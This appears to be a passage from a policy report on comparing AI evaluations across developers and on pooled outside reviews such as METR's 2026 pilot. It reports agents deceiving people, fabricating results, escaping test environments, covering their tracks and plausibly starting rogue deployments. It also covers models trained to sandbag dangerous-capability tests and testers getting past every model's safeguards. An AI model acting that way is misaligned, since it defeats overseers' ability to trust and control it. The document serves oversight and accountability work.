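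Each card shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether other reports of it differ. It gives no grades and sets no pass mark. A regulator could choose a plain-language summary, while a researcher could open the detailed settings behind it.

Published results often omit recommended documentation. The limit on answer length was missing for 95.6% of the combinations of model, test and metric, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing for 93.9%. Tests of AI agents never included the plan or the limits given to the agent. The median test had three of the 28 recommended fields (10.7%).

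The last figure probably makes reporting look worse than it is. Only 211 of the 635 tests had a matching record in the database that supplies many of the fields, so some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that complete documentation doesn't make a test good. A developer could fill in all 28 fields for a test that doesn't reflect how attackers work.

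The software's warning about conflicting scores uses a fixed 5% threshold and ignores chance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores on two identical runs would differ by more than five points about 44% of the time. A regulator that investigated every such warning would therefore waste much of its effort.

### Putting different tests on one scale

To compare candidates who sat different papers, examination boards often include some of the same questions in each paper and use them to work out which was harder. AI regulators could use this method, called score linking, to compare developers' tests.

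Suppose A and B each write their own cyber tasks but also include 200 shared ones:

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tasks | 70% | 70% |
| Shared tasks | 60% | 40% |

The models look equal on each developer's own tasks. Results on the shared tasks suggest that A's model is stronger and that A's own tasks are harder. To estimate by how much, a statistician converts each score to odds, the number of successes for each failure. On the shared tasks, A's model has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and B's has 40 to 60, or 0.67, so the odds for A's model are 2.25 times as high.

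If that ratio also holds for the other tasks, the regulator can predict how each model would do on the tasks it hasn't tried. Odds of 70 to 30 are 2.33:

- B's model on A's tasks: 2.33 / 2.25 = 1.04, or about 51%
- A's model on B's tasks: 2.33 × 2.25 = 5.25, or about 84%

The shared set has to be fairly large. With 200 shared tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 3.4, so A's lead is reasonably secure. With 20 tasks and the same percentages, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 8, so B's model could easily be the stronger one.

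Instead of sharing tasks, developers can each test the same reference model on their own tasks. If the model scored 50% on developer A's tasks and 70% on developer B's, the regulator would know that A's were harder without seeing either set. This might suit companies that want to keep dangerous test questions secret.

Linking assumes that all the tasks measure roughly the same ability. If the shared tasks involve finding software flaws and B's own tasks involve tricking employees into revealing passwords, the ratio from the shared tasks is of little use for B's tasks. The developers must also run the shared tasks in the same way, because linking corrects only for differences in difficulty. Otherwise, the ratio will include any advantage from A's better harness, and the regulator will mistake it for a stronger model.

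### One evaluator for every model

Many of these problems would disappear if a single organisation tested every developer's models. It could use the same tasks, staff and scoring rules throughout, and rerun old models whenever it changed a test. Its harness might still suit some models better than others, but it could publish results from two harnesses for every model, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

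One drawback is that every result would depend on one organisation. The Irregular incidents showed that one supplier's error can affect several developers at once, and with a single evaluator there would be no other results to reveal such an error. A single evaluator might also delay releases if several companies wanted to release models in the same month.

A second evaluator could retest some of the models, such as three out of ten chosen at random. If a fault in the first evaluation affected every model, the second evaluator would have a good chance of seeing it in any of the three. If the fault affected just one model, there would be only a 30% chance that the sample included that model. The second evaluator would need its own harness and tasks, since rerunning the first evaluator's software would repeat the same mistakes.

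Brundage and colleagues propose that outside audits follow a standardised process but leave auditors free to choose particular methods and follow up on problems. They also want auditors to set their own measures instead of merely confirming the ones a company has chosen. This would preserve some variety but make different auditors' conclusions harder to compare. A regulator could require every auditor to run a small common set of tests and leave the rest to the auditor's judgement.

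### When developers train for the test

The main objection to standard tests is that developers will train for them. A company that wants to advertise a high coding score can train its model on similar problems. On tests of dangerous abilities, it may prefer a low score, because crossing a threshold brings expensive safeguards. It could train the model to refuse or fail questions that resemble the official test while leaving most of the underlying ability intact. Scores would then be easier to compare but less informative about what the models can do.

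The usual safeguard against developers training on public questions is to keep other questions hidden. An evaluator might publish 200 questions and withhold another 200 of the same difficulty. If a model scored 30% on the public questions and 55% on the hidden ones, the gap would be far too large to be due to chance, and a likely explanation would be that the developer had trained the model to fail the public questions. If the scores matched, the evaluator could have more confidence in both, though the developer might have trained the model to fail at the whole topic.

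When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's computers, the hidden questions pass through the developer's systems and may remain in its logs. To keep them secret, the evaluator would need either a promise that the developer would delete them or a copy of the model to run elsewhere, and most developers would be reluctant to provide a copy. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding badly written questions. An independent panel could check the questions, but every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

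Another reply is to replace the questions regularly. If an evaluator changed a third of them each year, a leaked question would stay in the test for three years at most. The evaluator could use the remaining two-thirds to link one year's scores to the next. But those older questions are the most likely to have leaked. If a new model had learned their answers, it would do well on them and worse on the new ones, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the new questions were unusually hard. The evaluator would then adjust every score on the new questions upwards, including those of models that had never seen the old ones.

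The evaluator can guard against this by checking the shared questions one at a time. If most have become slightly easier for the latest models but five have suddenly become trivial, it should remove those five from the link. It could also keep a few old models available and run them on every new question, since a model whose training ended years ago can't have learned the answers. Developers would have to agree not to retire those models completely, or the evaluator would have to use open-weight ones.

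## Reviews that have covered several AI developers at once

Outside groups have examined several AI developers at once, almost always with the companies' consent. METR came closest to a pooled review in early 2026, when four developers let it study the AI agents they used internally. It found similar misbehaviour by agents from different companies, a pattern that no single company could have established from its own records. British government testers also found a weakness common to every model they examined. Other reviewers worked mainly from documents and learned more about companies' policies than about the dangers of their models.

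### Four companies and one public report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote one public report and released it in May.

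METR assessed companies rather than particular models, so it could repeat the exercise on a schedule without waiting for a product launch. The exercise could also cover models that companies use internally before release, which the EU's Model Reports may miss.

METR wanted to know whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It split the question into means, motive and opportunity.

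According to its *Progress Report* for March to June 2026, METR judged what the agents could do using four of its own benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also asked the companies how they used agents in their own work. Agents finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or finding software flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

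To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards, companies' private reports and its own tests, where some agents had cheated. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its instructions and how much it tried to hide this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments, made-up results and attempts to cover tracks. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

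On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied.

### The industry-level conclusion

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

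The finding about motive is the best result so far from any pooled review of AI developers. A company that saw its agents cheat might blame a badly designed task or a quirk of its own training. Similar behaviour at several companies makes those explanations less likely and suggests a cause in methods they all use. METR published its report in May, two months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so its readers had fair warning of that kind of behaviour. In September, METR's president discussed industry-wide patterns in the risks from agents before a Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

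The 44 incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, however, because they came from sources that differ between companies. A developer that publishes long system cards will probably contribute more incidents than one that publishes little. METR also depended on what the companies had noticed. It could not have heard about Anthropic's January incident, for example, because the company found it only in August.

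### What the companies could withhold

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information. But METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability:

- A company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of its non-public information.
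- Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety.

METR accepted these limits partly to protect its working relationships with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions.

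Readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the pilot and withdrew. That possibility weakens the claim that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust, because the claim covers only the companies that stayed, and a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave. It has less effect on the claim that agents at the participating companies could start such a deployment, which, if true, remains true regardless of which others left.

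The lack of comparisons limits what anyone can do with the result. METR's public conclusion might read much the same if one company's agents were far more dangerous than the other three's, so a regulator would not know which company to visit first. Each company received its own private report, but could not learn from it whether its safeguards were worse than its competitors'. North Sea managers similarly had no comparable figures for risk. METR presumably could have made some of these comparisons, since it had seen all four sets of evidence.

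### A second exercise with one company

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. The second exercise on its list, dated August to October, is almost certainly its 11-week study of Anthropic alone, published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In that study, METR had much deeper access but could no longer look across companies.

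| | February to March | August to October |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Main question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment, and how robust could it be? | How much is AI speeding up the company's AI research? |
| Main evidence | Internal models and their reasoning, incidents, company information | Scores of unreleased models, internal estimates of progress, staff interviews |
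| Redactions | METR noted those it considered highly relevant | METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on it |

METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is weak evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews in which people judged their own work. METR also cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly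 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

If other developers have sped up as much, many of their forecasts are out of date. A developer that expected to reach its next danger level in 12 months at the old pace would reach it in about six at 1.9 times that pace (12 / 1.9 = 6.3), or roughly four to eight using METR's interval. This assumes that danger grows in step with benchmark scores, which may be wrong. A regulator would still want to know whether several developers were relying on the old pace, and couldn't learn that from a study of one company.

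METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If several companies' public reports contained the same kind of understatement, they would appear to confirm one another, and someone pooling them could repeat the error.

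Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. That is a serious reason not to publish the details, but not a reason to withhold them from a regulator that can hold documents in confidence.

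### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

The terms for outside evaluators changed quickly during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of the October review, which covered another part of its risk report, and redact any passage. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They saw only the internal version of the risk report, under terms they agreed to before Anthropic announced a new arrangement.

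Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. The six-person team has office space and company hardware, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings about risk. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question these without revealing what was removed. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

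Some protections that companies have discussed would make pooled review harder. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the chance of leaks between competitors, but it would also mean that no embedded evaluator could notice the same weakness at two companies. An organisation could send a separate team to each developer, but the teams would need permission to compare findings, and at least some existing contracts let a developer block others from publishing its confidential information.

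METR has since proposed a common set of questions for assessing the risk that developers lose control of their AI. The questions cover a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating its research. If several developers answered all three questions in the same period, METR could combine the breadth of its first exercise with some of the depth of its second.

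### Scoring what companies have written

Reviewers don't need anyone's permission to score public documents. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in other safety-critical industries and covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them.

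The companies scored between 8% and 35%. SaferAI then calculated that an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. This figure is more useful to a regulator than the ranking, because it means that a company copying its competitors would reach only about half the maximum score. On many criteria, even the best framework fell well short. Besides the missing numerical risk tolerances, hardly any company had specified a capability level at which it would pause development, or a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

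This is an industry-wide finding, but only about companies' written policies. A company may follow good practices that it never wrote down, or write down practices that it doesn't follow, as HSE discovered when it visited oil platforms whose operators had claimed to be better than average. The percentages also depend on which criteria SaferAI chose and how it weighted them. And once a score becomes important, a company can raise it by improving how its policies are written, without changing its practices.

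The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gives companies letter grades in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven companies using 33 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public information and sent the companies a questionnaire, which some did not complete. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep much more powerful systems under control.

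That last result suggests a shared gap, since every company was trying to build such systems and none had convinced the panel that it could control them. But the index is mainly a ranking. An overall grade combines matters as different as whistleblower policies and dangerous-capability tests, so two companies with the same grade may have different weaknesses. The panel also had less information about some companies than others, which makes it hard to tell poor safety from poor disclosure. The 2025 grades are now a weak guide to where any company stands, because developers have since changed their models and frameworks.

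### Answers to a common questionnaire

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima Process in 2023. Developers can volunteer to answer a common questionnaire about how they follow its code of conduct, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects the answers. The OECD's first analysis, in 2025, covered 20 organisations, from OpenAI and Google to much smaller companies. Larger technology companies generally reported more developed practices.

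The OECD used a common questionnaire, so all the organisations answered under the same headings, which avoided a problem that METR and SaferAI had to work around. But the organisations described themselves in free text, and the OECD did not verify their answers. If 15 of the 20 reported using red teams, a reader would learn that red-teaming was common, but not whether any of the teams were good. The sample also mixed companies that train frontier models with companies that mostly use other companies' models. The analysis is a useful description of common practice, and a regulator could use it to decide what to ask next, but it did not identify an industry-wide risk.

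### One government tester and many models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses test results instead of companies' descriptions. The institute sorted its cyber tasks into four difficulty levels, from work for technical non-experts to work for experts. It tested autonomy in three areas: basic precursor skills, simplified self-replication and simplified AI research. It plotted the results by model release date.

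The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Capabilities had risen quickly in most of the areas it measured, and its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried, although some systems took far more effort than others. This is an industry-wide risk, since none of the developers it tested had solved the problem.

Because one organisation ran the tests, differences in developers' own methods did not affect the trend. But the whole trend depended on the institute's choice of tasks and its skill at elicitation. If its staff got better at running agents between 2024 and 2025, some of the apparent progress would come from their improvement rather than the models'. The institute also left most models unnamed, so readers could follow the industry's overall progress but not compare companies. It relied on developers' cooperation for early access and could not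 require it.

### Evidence before verification

All these reviewers had to work with whatever developers had chosen to record or show them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks this is the main obstacle. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says that companies' claims about the risk of losing control are too vague to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore proposes that outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do when testing hypotheses, before anyone tries to audit safety cases.

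Cotra's argument counts against a pooled review that only compares documents, since comparing vague claims doesn't make them precise. It counts less against SaferAI's kind of work, which identifies what nobody has written down and so helps investigators decide where to look. Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. She writes that researchers at AI companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, and that private sharing between developers has proved very difficult.

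Cotra and McCandlish disagree less than they seem to, because they have different information in mind. Competitors could become safer if Anthropic published exactly how it monitors its agents, but publishing exactly what had sped up its research might mostly make them faster. Some evidence would make them both safer and faster, and for now Anthropic decides which details are too useful to release.

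### What compulsion would change

A regulator with the power to demand answers could have run METR's pilot without letting developers withdraw quietly. It could also have put the same questions to developers that did not take part, such as xAI, and decided for itself whether to compare developers. In the EU, the AI Office already has much of this power. It would still have to protect trade secrets, so the public might see no more than it did from METR.

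A regulator with the power to compel disclosure might also have obtained evidence sooner. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that they needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Both praised the access they eventually got. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A regulator would have less reason to soften its wording because it doesn't depend on an invitation.

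Legal power would not have revealed incidents that nobody had noticed, such as Anthropic's in January.

Compelling developers to answer questions would probably make them less candid. In its second exercise, METR interviewed Anthropic's researchers and learned of early "signs of life" that AI might soon contribute to model training on its own. An employee who knew that a regulator could use the interview in a case against the company would probably be more careful about sharing such an impression, and a lawyer might answer instead. Companies might also stop writing down their doubts, or search less thoroughly for incidents they would have to report. There is little direct evidence of this in AI, because hardly anyone has compelled developers to answer such questions, but it is plausible because airlines refused to share their data without protection from punishment.

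How much candor a regulator would lose by compelling answers would depend on the question. Developers have little room to be less candid about facts such as the name of a testing supplier, the version of a harness or the number of incidents in their records, and a false answer would be fairly easy to expose. Opinions about how soon a model might become dangerous are easier to withhold and almost impossible to check. A regulator could compel every developer to provide the facts and ask for opinions in interviews that it had agreed not to use for enforcement. It would have to convince the people it interviewed that it would keep this promise after a serious accident.
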